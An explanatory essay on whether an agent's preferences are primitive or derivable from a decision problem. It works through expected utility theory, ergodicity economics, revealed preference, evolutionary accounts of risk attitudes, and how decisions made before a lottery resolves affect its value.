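# Are preferences primitive, or can they be derived from the structure of a decision problem?

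## Preferences, utility functions and the parts of a decision problem

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they may not know what will result. An agent is usually a person, but can also be a firm or anything else that deliberates and acts. Economists use the theory to explain why people insure their houses or turn down bets, and philosophers use it to ask when such choices are rational. The standard theory takes an agent's preferences as given. It sets conditions on how those preferences must relate to one another, but gives no reason why one person should like a gamble that another refuses.

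Since the early 2010s, Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory and colleagues have argued that much of the reason people accept or refuse risks lies outside the agent. Their programme, ergodicity economics, assumes that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over the long run, and derives which bets they should take from how their wealth changes. If that is right, some of what economists record as a taste for or against risk is a response to circumstances. Judging the claim requires being clear about what counts as a preference, what a utility function is, and which parts of a decision problem belong to the agent.

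### Ranking sure outcomes

A preference is an agent's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a comparative attitude, in which preferring one option to another means taking it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Most philosophers treat this attitude as a judgement that explains the agent's choices. Many economists have instead identified a preference with the pattern of choice itself, a view called revealed preference theory. On this view, a person whose choices change has almost by definition changed preferences, unless the preferences concern something broader than the available options.

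An agent may rank final outcomes, such as owning $110 or $90 next week. The same agent may also rank gambles over those outcomes, or whole plans for dealing with whatever next week brings. We learn little from being told that someone's preferences have changed unless we know which of these rankings changed.

The simplest case involves no risk. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent this ranking, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300. Theorists call such numbers ordinal utilities. They show only the order of the options, not the distances between them, so averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two pairs of prospects, where each member of a pair has an even chance. If the first pair has ordinal utilities of 2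 and 4 and the second has 0 and 5, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four prospects in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A theory of risky choice uses averages, so it needs utility numbers whose differences are meaningful. We can get these numbers from an agent's preferences between lotteries. Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that "lottery" is a technical term for any option whose possible outcomes have probabilities that the agent knows, or is willing to act as if she knew. Some surgeries and some government bonds are lotteries in this sense.

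Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the distance between sure outcomes by the risks an agent would take for them. Suppose the traveller can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 0.75. Setting them at 1 and 5 puts Bangkok at 4, which changes only the zero and the unit of the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These numbers are cardinal utilities, and from here on "utility function" means a function that assigns them to outcomes.

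The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern defended this claim with a theorem that starts from four conditions, or axioms, on how the agent ranks lotteries.

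- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for a modest gain.
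- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then she also prefers a chance of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C is.

Independence is the most important of the axioms because it allows the value of a lottery to be a sum with one term for each outcome. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the traveller goes to her chosen city or to Amsterdam. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, the axiom requires her to prefer "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, Amsterdam on tails", because the outcome on tails is the same in both and should make no difference. Theorists disagree about whether a rational agent has to obey the axiom.

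The theorem states that an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function reproduces that ranking. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem takes the ranking as given and derives the utility function from it. Stefánsson says that the agent can only be "represented as" maximising expected utility, since the numbers need not correspond to anything she would recognise in her own thinking. The axioms exclude incoherent rankings but do not favour one coherent ranking over another. A timid investor and a reckless one can both satisfy all four axioms, with utility functions of quite different shapes.

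The theorem also rests on the less conspicuous assumption that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same probabilities to the same outcomes, however many stages they take. Stefánsson lists this as a separate axiom. For example, a chance to win £5,000 by tossing three heads in a row is worth the same as a chance to win £5,000 by drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. The assumption is important for repeated bets because it lets a theorist treat a long series of tosses as a single lottery over where the series ends.

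### Risk aversion as curvature

Suppose someone who owns $100 can bet on one toss of a fair coin. If she bets, she will end up with $150 on heads and $60 on tails. Her expected wealth would be $105, so she would bet if she cared only about expected wealth. Whether she bets depends on the shape of her utility function, as four simple functions of wealth illustrate.

| Utility of wealth x | Expected utility of the toss | Sure sum that is equally good | Choice at $100 |
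|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 13,050 | $114.24 | bet |
| x | 105 | $105.00 | bet |
| √x | 9.997 | $99.93 | refuse, narrowly |
| ln x | 4.552 | $94.87 | refuse |

All four people obey the axioms. The first person's utility function curves upwards, so each further dollar adds more utility than the last, and economists call that person risk seeking. The second person's function is a straight line, and that person is risk neutral. The square root and the logarithm are concave, meaning that they curve downwards, so a dollar adds less utility the more dollars the person already has. Within expected utility theory, risk aversion is this concavity. The usual measure of it is −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which the function's slope falls at wealth w, divided by the slope itself. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit this measure to John Pratt. At $100 it is 0.01 for the logarithm,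 0.005 for the square root and zero for the straight line.

Several founders of the theory resisted reading the curve as a report on how much the person enjoys money. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty meaningless. For example, two people may both insist that the step from £0 to £50 is worth exactly as much to them as the step from £50 to £100, yet one accepts an even bet of £100 while the other detests gambling and refuses. Expected utility theory can record this difference only in the curve, so they get different curves even though they value sure money alike. Stefánsson reports the standard economists' reply, that the function exists to predict choices and does not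 have to depict a state of mind. That reply is coherent, but a curve that merely summarises choices cannot also explain them, and it leaves open whether its shape comes from a dislike of risk, a declining use for money, or something about the bets themselves.

### What a decision problem contains

Stefánsson defines a decision problem as two or more options, the outcomes each could have, and the states of the world that determine which outcome occurs. For a commuter choosing between driving and taking the train, the states are how heavy the traffic is and how the trains run, and the outcomes are arriving on time and arriving late. When the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, economists speak of choice under risk. Savage's 1954 theory covers cases where the probabilities aren't given. He defined an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella,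 for example, is the act that assigns a very comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable wet one to rain.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) breaks the standard procedure into steps. For each action, the agent lists the possible events and assigns each a probability and a change in wealth. She then applies a utility function, averages the resulting changes in utility, and picks the action with the highest average. The utility function represents the agent's tastes, while the other inputs are part of the decision problem.

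When one choice leads to others, the problem also includes the set of later choices, the horizon and the bet structure. The horizon is the time, or the number of rounds, between a choice and the point at which results count. It is short for a person saving for a house she will buy next spring and long for a pension fund. The bet structure is the way a bet's results combine with existing wealth and with the results of other bets. An agent can choose one step at a time, or she can choose a policy, which is a plan for every situation that may arise. For example, "Bet as long as I have more than $50, then stop" is a policy, and "Bet now" is only its first step.

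How outcomes are described also matters. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) consider a $20 bet on a coin toss. The traditional description is a choice between keeping one's current wealth, W, and taking an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. They found this psychologically unrealistic because people think of small sums as gains and losses, and rarely as slightly different totals. On their view, preferences are over changes in wealth rather than final wealth.

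Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that the axioms of expected utility theory don't specify what the prizes are. They rework an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin to show how much the theory's implications can depend on the answer. Imagine a person who would refuse an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth above $100. Suppose first that the prizes are amounts of final wealth and that her utility function is concave. Each additional $210 of wealth must then cut the value of a further dollar to at most 100/110 of what it was, and the cuts compound. If one dollar at her present wealth is worth one unit of utility, no gain can add more than 2,310 units, whereas losing $1,680 removes about 2,400. She must therefore refuse any even bet that risks $1,680, however large the possible gain.

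The prizes can instead be defined as changes in wealth. Cox and Sadiraj give a utility function for gains and losses under which a person refuses the $110 bet at every level of wealth but would risk $1,680 for $3,412, which is cautious but hardly absurd. Both versions satisfy the axioms, and the small bet is the same in both. The extreme conclusion therefore depends on what a theorist assumes an outcome is before measuring anyone's preferences.

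### One coin, repeated in two ways

The $100 bet for an even chance of $150 or $60 comes from Peters and Gell-Mann's *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), where the stake is one dollar. They used it to argue that a gamble, which can repeat in at least two ways, is an incomplete problem unless the way it repeats is stated.

In additive repetition, each round adds or subtracts a sum that does not depend on wealth, here $50 gained for heads and $40 lost for tails. In multiplicative repetition, each round multiplies wealth by a factor, here 1.5 for heads and 0.6 for tails. In this second case, the bettor must stake all their wealth on every toss. Letting them stake only a fraction would change the problem.

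Both players start with $100, and the first toss has the same stakes in both versions, but the second does not. After a head, the multiplicative player has $150, and a tail then costs her $60, while the additive player would lose only $40. After a tail, the multiplicative player has $60, and a head wins back only $30. One head and one tail, in either order, leave the additive player with $110 and the multiplicative player with $90.

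| Two tosses | Probability | Additive version | Multiplicative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| two heads | 1/4 | $200 | $225 |
| one of each | 1/2 | $110 | $90 |
| two tails | 1/4 | $20 | $36 |
| average | | $110 | $110.25 |

The multiplicative version has a slightly higher average than the additive one. A person whose utility function is a straight line would therefore accept both series and, if she had to choose, would take the multiplicative one. Yet the multiplicative player ends up with less than she started with in three cases out of four, and the additive player in only one. The difference between their results grows in longer series. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the additive player has $600 and the multiplicative player has 52 cents, while the average over all possible multiplicative series is above $13,000 because of a few very lucky ones.

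Neither version describes real wealth accurately. Three tails at the start of the additive series leave the player $20 in debt, so the player needs a lender to continue. Peters and Gell-Mann note that additive repetition gives a millionaire and a person with no money the same chance of gaining $10,000, which is acceptable only as an approximation for very small bets. They consider multiplicative repetition closer to how wealth usually behaves. They also object to treating a bet as if it stood outside time, since a person who loses her house cannot bet it again.

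Suppose someone agrees to play the additive series and refuses the multiplicative one. An observer who looks only at the first toss sees her accept a lottery between $150 and $60 once and refuse the same lottery another time. No single utility function of wealth after that toss makes her strictly prefer the bet in one case and strictly prefer her $100 in the other. A linear utility function fits her acceptance and a logarithmic one fits her refusal, so she seems to have switched functions. Peters and Adamou predict this kind of change in what they call the "apparent utility function" when the way wealth evolves changes, and *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay of March 2026, likewise treats the effective utility function as varying with the environment.

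An observer who considers each series as a whole sees two different lotteries, and one fixed utility function can rank them this way. Suppose each series lasts two tosses and the player cares only about whether she ends above, at or below $100, with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively. Her expected utility is 0.75 for the additive series, 0.5 for staying at home and 0.25 for the multiplicative series. She therefore takes the additive series and refuses the multiplicative one because the lotteries differ, while her utility function stays the same.

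## Three senses in which preferences can be primitive

A player who cares only about whether she ends above, at or below $100 will accept two additive tosses and refuse two multiplicative ones. The structure of the bets explains why her answers differ, but not why she cares about the $100 mark, which the example assumes. Theorists call something primitive when they start from it rather than derive it from something else. The claim that preferences are primitive can mean at least three things, and people sometimes argue for one of them and then assume another without argument.

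- The formal claim is that a theory of choice starts with an agent's preferences and constructs her utility function from them.
- The explanatory claim is that nothing deeper accounts for her having those preferences.
- The normative claim is that nobody can criticise her preferences as irrational, except perhaps for failing to fit together.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. A surgeon, for example, might accept only the formal claim. He works out a patient's utilities by asking what risks she would take to avoid a long hospital stay, so her preferences are his starting point. But he thinks her dread of hospitals comes from an illness she had at six, and that she would be foolish to give up ten years of life to avoid a week on a ward.

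A retail economist might hold that preferences are primitive only in the explanatory sense. Her theory starts from purchases recorded on till receipts and defines customers' preferences by them. She believes that nothing further explains why one customer buys lottery tickets and another never does. Still, she thinks that a man who knows the odds and spends his rent on tickets wants the wrong things. A biologist may derive an animal's preferences from how many offspring each way of behaving produces. She neither starts from preferences nor regards them as unexplained, yet she may hold that it makes no sense to call any creature's preferences mistaken, including her own.

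### Where the construction starts

Economists once derived preference from utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most of them assumed that people pursue pleasure, which utility measured, and that a person prefers X to Y because X gives her more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. This made preference the basic notion, and it remained so when Ramsey and then von Neumann and Morgenstern derived cardinal utilities from it.

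Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, but Savage derives them, along with utilities, from the agent's ranking of acts. Suppose someone would rather have £50 if it rains tomorrow than £50 if a coin she regards as fair lands heads. The prize is the same, so her choice shows that she thinks rain is more likely than heads and gives it a probability above one half. Enough comparisons of this kind determine all her probabilities, and her utilities can then be derived too.

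The order of definitions is partly a matter of convenience. Logicians usually start with "at least as good as" and define strict preference and indifference from it. Johan van Benthem has proposed defining preference from "good" and "bad", so that x ranks above y if x is good and y is not when only the two are compared. A theorist's choice of starting point is therefore poor evidence about what causes what. The formal claim is true of the standard theory, but it does not settle the other two claims.

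Economists also disagree about whether a ranking or a set of choices comes first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson turned the objection to utility against preference itself. His colleagues no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, and he wrote that many would argue introspection does no better with the rates at which people would exchange one good for another, on which the newer theory relied. He proposed to start from choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Later economists proved that when a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, a single ranking reproduces them all. In revealed preference theory, that ranking is simply a compact description of the choices. Samuelson may not have held this view for long. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938.

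Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, largely defends the way economists use preferences, but he thinks preferences are judgements of what is better, all things considered. The main difficulty for the revealed preference view is that choices depend on beliefs, not only on preferences. A commuter who takes the bus because she wrongly believes the trains are on strike has not revealed a preference for buses. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must take account of such beliefs, but only when describing the options. On this view, the train was not one of the commuter's options because she thought it was unavailable, and her preference can still be just a choice among the options she thought she had.

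Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues further that the mental reading assumes too much about people's psychology. Whether someone chooses coffee may depend on whether she is running late and whether there is enough left for her flatmate. To describe her choices as consistent, a theorist has to include such details in the options. Thoma doubts that people rank options described so finely, since their motives are usually coarser, like wanting coffee. She also points out that researchers have applied the theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

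If a preference is only a pattern of choice, then "she chose coffee because she prefers it" seems to explain her choice by citing that same choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can explain choices without citing a cause, by showing that many separate choices belong to one pattern. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, thinks economists don't need an explicit definition of preference.

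This dispute affects what counts as deriving a preference. If preferences are patterns of choice, a theorist who derives which bets a person will take has derived that person's preferences. If they are judgements, the theorist may have derived only the person's ranking of bets from an unchanged judgement about what wealth is for. Many disagreements about whether preferences "change" between one bet and many arise from these two meanings of "preference".

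### What could explain a preference

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) write that economists traditionally treat tastes as "unchallengeable axioms". Once an economist traces a difference in behaviour to a difference in tastes, the economic explanation stops, and anything further is left to psychologists. Stigler and Becker propose instead to assume that tastes hardly change and hardly differ between people, and to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, including ones that are hard to see.

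One of their examples is that people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it. In their model, people want appreciation rather than hours of listening. They produce appreciation from time and skill, and past listening builds the skill. Suppose an hour of someone's time is worth $20 and at first yields one unit of appreciation. After years of practice it yields two, so each unit costs her $10 of time instead of $20. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, while her taste for it stays the same.

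Heroin works the other way, since each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose a dose gives ten units of euphoria at first and five later. A user who will accept a drop from ten units to eight, but no lower, has to go from one dose to 1.6. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though his preferences haven't changed.

These explanations account for differences between people and between times. Stigler and Becker still assume a shared taste for appreciation or euphoria, so they keep primitive preferences but use them to explain less. They also admit that they have not dealt with risk aversion, "one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions concerning tastes". And they hold that stable tastes rule out time preference, the tendency to value a reward less just because it comes later, which is itself a specific assumption about what people prefer.

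The hypothesis is hard to refute, because an economist can always attribute a change in behaviour to some skill that nobody has measured. Stigler and Becker concede that it does not permit direct proof and ask to be judged by results. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014), which borrows their title, reports a field experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities and measured their confidence and their attitudes to risk and competition. Individuals differed considerably at a given time, which seems to conflict with the idea that tastes are much the same in everyone. A defender could reply that an attitude to risk is not a basic taste and depends on a person's wealth and prospects, but would need to show how it depends on them.

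Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, trace preferences to the agent's own psychology. On their account, she attends to some properties of the options and ignores others, and her preferences follow from a more basic weighing of combinations of properties. In their example, someone ranks cakes that are both sweet and healthy first, then cakes that are only healthy, then cakes that are only sweet, then cakes that are neither. While she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. Once health comes to mind, she prefers the healthy one, though her weighing of the properties hasn't changed.

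The model has the merit of being testable. In one version, people never attend to more than three properties at once. Their rankings can then have at most eight levels, because three yes-or-no properties allow eight combinations. Finding nine levels in an experiment would refute that version.

Dietrich and List doubt that new information about the options can explain every change of preference like the cake buyer's. A man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects to be tempted inside. He foresees the change in what he will want, so new information cannot explain it.

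Dietrich and List leave risk aside, but their idea extends fairly easily to bets. A person who stops thinking about the next toss and starts thinking about how losses compound might reverse her choice, as the cake buyer does. Dietrich and List do not explain why an agent weighs such considerations as she does. They treat that weighing as primitive, as the older theory treated preferences.

Natural selection could cause that too. In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins (2024) turns the coin toss from Peters and Gell-Mann into a model of reproduction. Cautious parents have exactly one offspring each, while gamblers have an even chance of 1.5 or 0.6, which can be read as averages over many parents. If each parent has its own toss, the gamblers multiply by about 1.05 per generation, so 10,000 of them become 1.3 million in a hundred generations, while 10,000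 cautious parents are still 10,000. A lone gambler among cautious parents usually leaves no lasting line, and in Collins's 10,000 simulations the gambling type spread only about 30 per cent of the time. But once a line has a few members, their separate tosses make it less likely to die out.

The result reverses if a whole line shares each toss, as it would if a drought struck all its members together. The line then multiplies by 1.5 or 0.6, typically shrinks by about 5 per cent per generation, and comes to be outnumbered by the cautious type. Collins borrows a second example from the economist Andrew Lo, who imagines animals called tribbles that breed once, either in a valley or on a plateau, and have three offspring. In three generations out of four, the sun kills all the young on the plateau. In the others, a flood kills all those in the valley. Breeding in the valley gives the highest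 expected number of surviving offspring, 2.25, but a type that always breeds there dies out in the first flood. In the type that grows fastest in the long run, three quarters of the members breed in the valley and one quarter on the plateau, and the type multiplies by about 1.7 per generation.

Selection therefore favours either a high average or a high long-run growth rate, depending on whether relatives share their risks. Collins takes this idea from older work in biology, which the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have used to study how preferences evolve.

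*Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kendiukhov, 2024) reports simulations in which risk aversion also evolves, but they establish less. A thousand agents predict how much wealth will grow per toss of the multiplicative coin. Each prediction is an expected value based on the agent's own estimate of the chance of heads, which starts at one half. In each generation, Kendiukhov tosses the coin a thousand times, keeps the ten agents whose predictions come closest to the actual growth, averages their estimates, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies. The estimates settle near 39 per cent, which makes the expected factor per toss about 0.95, the same factor by which wealth changes per toss over a long series.

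In Kendiukhov's model, agents evolve pessimism about a fair coin, and no utility function becomes curved. The survival rule also builds in the result, because it rewards the agents that best predict long-run growth. If Kendiukhov had instead rewarded predictions of a large crowd's average wealth after one toss, the agents' estimates of the coin's probability would have stayed around one half. Collins's agents survive by having offspring, so his model can at least be used to test which attitude selection favours.

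If some evolutionary account of our attitudes to risk is correct, the explanatory claim is false, because a deeper fact explains those attitudes. But that fact concerns the droughts and floods our ancestors faced, which are not part of the bet someone is considering today. She already has the attitude when she comes to the bet, so explaining her preference this way does not derive it from the decision problem.

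### Hume and his critics

A causal history does not show whether a preference is reasonable. David Hume thought that preferences by themselves could be neither reasonable nor unreasonable. In a 1739 passage that Dietrich and List quote, he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume thought a preference was open to criticism only if it rested on a false belief, and then the fault was in the belief.

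Most economists hold the milder view that preferences must at least be consistent. The usual argument for this is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer swaps her A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of earlier trades, but a collector who sees what the dealer is doing may stop.

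The philosopher John Broome has argued that the milder view collapses into Hume's. Suppose that a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If a critic calls these preferences circular, she can reply that Amsterdam after turning down Cardiff is a different outcome from Amsterdam after turning down Bangkok. If every such distinction counts, her preferences are not circular, and the rule against circular preferences rules out nothing. To give the rule some force, the critic must say that this difference is not worth caring about. But that criticizes what she prefers, which the milder view was supposed to avoid. A bettor who accepts a toss in one series and refuses it in another can make the same reply, so whether she is inconsistent depends on whether the series counts as part of the outcome.

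Some critics challenge an agent's preferences by appealing to other preferences the agent already has. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person fitted with a device that has a thousand settings above zero, each slightly more painful than the one before. Every week he may turn the dial up one step for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step seems worth the money because the added pain is negligible. Yet he may end up in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to zero. His preferences about single steps then lead to an outcome he ranks below his starting point, so a critic can fault them without asking him to adopt any new preference.

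Immanuel Kant went further and held that reason judges ends as well as means. He considered an end acceptable only if everyone could adopt it. Dietrich and List express such demands as limits on how an agent may weigh properties or on which properties she should consider at all. They observe that many economists make such a demand without admitting it when they assume that rational people are self-interested. A theory on which every rational person wants her wealth to grow would also contain such a demand, unless this aim could be derived from something other than a view about what people should want.

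### The case for primitive preferences

The main argument that a decision problem cannot supply preferences is short.

1. A decision problem lists the available acts, the possible events and their probabilities, the outcomes, and any later choices.
2. Two agents can face the same problem and rank the acts differently.
3. They can do so without either of them making a mistake.

The problem therefore does not fix the ranking, and a theorist has to add something about the agent. For example, four players with $100 each consider two tosses of the coin in its additive and multiplicative versions, and they agree on all the probabilities and payoffs.

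| What the player cares about | Additive series | Keeping $100 | Multiplicative series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ending above $100 (1), at it (1/2) or below it (0) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| average final wealth | $110 | $100 | $110.25 |
| average logarithm of final wealth, as a sure sum | $83.41 | $100 | $90 |
| chance of having at least $220 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

No two players rank the three options the same way. The player who uses the logarithm ranks the additive series last, while the player who wants to end above $100 ranks it first.

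The best objection to the first premise is that a decision problem may already contain preferences, because someone has to decide what matters before writing down the outcomes. Thoma notes that outcomes are supposed to capture what is relevant to the agent's choice, or what she cares about. The table records only final wealth, but a player might hate to see her money fall to $60 on the way. For her, a head followed by a tail is a different outcome from a tail followed by a head, though she ends with $90 either way. This objection undermines the separation between agent and problem, but it doesn't help those who want to derive preferences from the problem, since it suggests that they will only recover preferences somebody already put in.

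One can argue against the second premise, in the spirit of Stigler and Becker, that people who choose differently are never really in the same position. Suppose two bettors have the same logarithmic utility function and are offered a single toss that turns $100 into $150 or $60. For the one who owns nothing else, the bet is as bad as losing about $5. For the one with another $10,000 in the bank, it is as good as a gift of about $4.90. Their difference in wealth explains what looks like a difference in their taste for risk. Many disagreements about bets may have this kind of explanation, but to reject the premise one must suppose that all disagreements do. Even then, the logarithmic function would remain an assumption about people's tastes, although everyone shared it.

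A critic of the third premise will say that one of the players has made a mistake. This objection is most plausible for long series, where a few enormous fortunes keep the average high. When Collins simulated 10,000 people who each played a hundred multiplicative tosses, 86 per cent lost money. Someone who agrees to play because the average is high appears to have misunderstood what is likely to happen to her.

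Perhaps she has, and many people would. But she may also understand the figures perfectly and want the small chance of a fortune more than she minds the likely loss. Her critic must then argue that nobody should care so much about unlikely gains. That is a judgement about preferences, and the list of acts, events and outcomes does not contain it. Hume rejected judgements of this kind, and Kant's followers would have to defend them.

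### Weak and strong derivation

The argument rules out deriving preferences entirely from the decision problem, but the structure of the problem could still determine much about them. It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of derivation.

In a weak derivation, a basic preference and the decision problem together yield the agent's ranking of the options in front of her:

ranking of acts = f(basic preference, decision problem)

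The result is an induced preference. A wish to end above $100 induces a liking for the additive series and a dislike of the multiplicative one. Similarly, a small bird's need to survive the night can induce it to gamble for food at dusk. A strong derivation gets the ranking from the problem alone, without any basic preference, so every agent who understands the problem must rank the acts the same way or be in error.

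We can test whether the decision problem contributes anything by changing it while holding the basic preference fixed. The first player in the table gives opposite answers to the two series, so the bet structure clearly contributes. Changing the basic preference while holding the problem fixed tests whether the problem alone determines the player's ranking. The four players then give four different rankings, so in this case it does not. A theorist who performs only the first test can easily get the impression that structure explains everything.

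Some derivations look strong because the preference they need is so common that it goes unstated. Suppose a coin pays $150 on heads and $101 on tails, and the alternative is to keep $100. Accepting pays more whichever way the coin lands, but deriving the choice from that fact requires a preference for more money over less. The first three players in the table would accept at once. The fourth needs $220, which neither option can give her, so she has no reason to care which she gets.

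This is hardly a serious weakness, because weak derivations differ greatly in how much they assume about the agent, and the best of them explain a wide range of behaviour while assuming very little. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so we can use a derivation from that premise to predict what nearly everyone will do. A derivation that starts from a need for exactly $220 applies to very few people.

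We can test a claim to have derived a rule of choice from the problem alone by trying to describe a person who understands the problem completely, makes no error of reasoning, and still chooses differently. If such a person is possible, the derivation has used a preference somewhere, perhaps in the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise, the date at which results count, or the weight given to very unlikely outcomes. Peters and his colleagues assume that the agent aims for long-run growth. If that aim is something people want, their derivation is weak, even if nearly all of the rule follows from the way wealth changes. A strong derivation would have to obtain the aim from the problem as well.

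## How later choices and deadlines shape attitudes to risk

People often have to make other decisions before they learn how a gamble has turned out. A couple may take out a mortgage before they know whether both will keep their jobs. These decisions affect what the gamble is worth, and since about 1970 economists have used them to derive attitudes to risk. The derivation is weak because it starts from a basic preference.

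Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, studied how the timing of decisions affects attitudes to risk. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) summarizes the early result that if someone must make consumption decisions before a lottery resolves, the lottery's value to her will not equal its expected utility.

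### A lease signed before the news

Suppose a woman must decide in February whether to lease a larger flat, but won't hear until March whether her firm is giving her a bonus. Signing the lease has a utility of 10 if she gets the bonus and 0 if she doesn't, since she would then struggle with the rent. Staying where she is has a utility of 6 with the bonus and 4 without it. These utilities are cardinal, so she can average them.

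| Chance of the bonus | Sign | Don't sign | Better of the two | Value if she heard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 60% | 6 | 5.2 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

She should sign if the chance of the bonus is above one half. A 60 per cent chance is therefore worth 6 to her.

In general, let p be a lottery that gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let a be an action that she must choose before p resolves. The value of the lottery is what she gets on average from the best action:

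V(p) = max over a of [p₁u(x₁, a) + p₂u(x₂, a) + … + pₙu(xₙ, a)]

If she had only one action, V would be an ordinary expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities. With several actions, each has its own linear expected utility, and V equals the highest of them at any given probabilities.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether she faces lottery p or lottery q, and that she won't learn how the coin landed until after she has acted. Facing p alone, she could choose the best action for p, and facing q alone, the best action for q. Facing the mixture, she needs one action for both. The mixture therefore cannot be worth more than the average of the two lotteries, and it is worth less if no single action is best for both:

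V(½p + ½q) ≤ ½V(p) + ½V(q)

The same holds for a coin with any bias, and a function with this property is called convex.

Her ranking of lotteries can then violate the independence axiom. Suppose the firm may also post her abroad, which pays 2 if she has signed the lease and 6 if she hasn't. If she knew she was going, she wouldn't sign, so a posting that is certain is worth 6, the same as a 60 per cent chance of the bonus. Independence implies that an even mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. But the mixture is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 if she signs and ½ × 5.2 + ½ × 6 = 5.6 if she doesn't, so even with her better choice it is worse than either lottery alone.

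Raising the chance of the bonus slightly, to 62 per cent, produces a reversal. The bonus lottery is then worth 6.2, so she prefers it to the posting. But a coin toss between the lottery and the posting is worth only 5.62, so she prefers the certain posting to the coin toss.

Her arithmetic is correct, and her underlying preferences, which rank lotteries over complete outcomes such as "bonus, with the lease signed", obey the axiom. The violation arises only when a theorist describes the lotteries by the firm's decision and leaves out the lease. If she could see the coin land before signing, the mixture would be worth 6 again, so it is worth 0.4 less because she has to act without knowing which lottery she faces. Whether such a violation could ever be irrational is a separate dispute.

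This convexity, which amounts to a dislike of finding out late, is in the probabilities and not in wealth. It would remain even if the woman's utility were linear in money, so it is different from the curvature of a utility function, though the two are easy to confuse.

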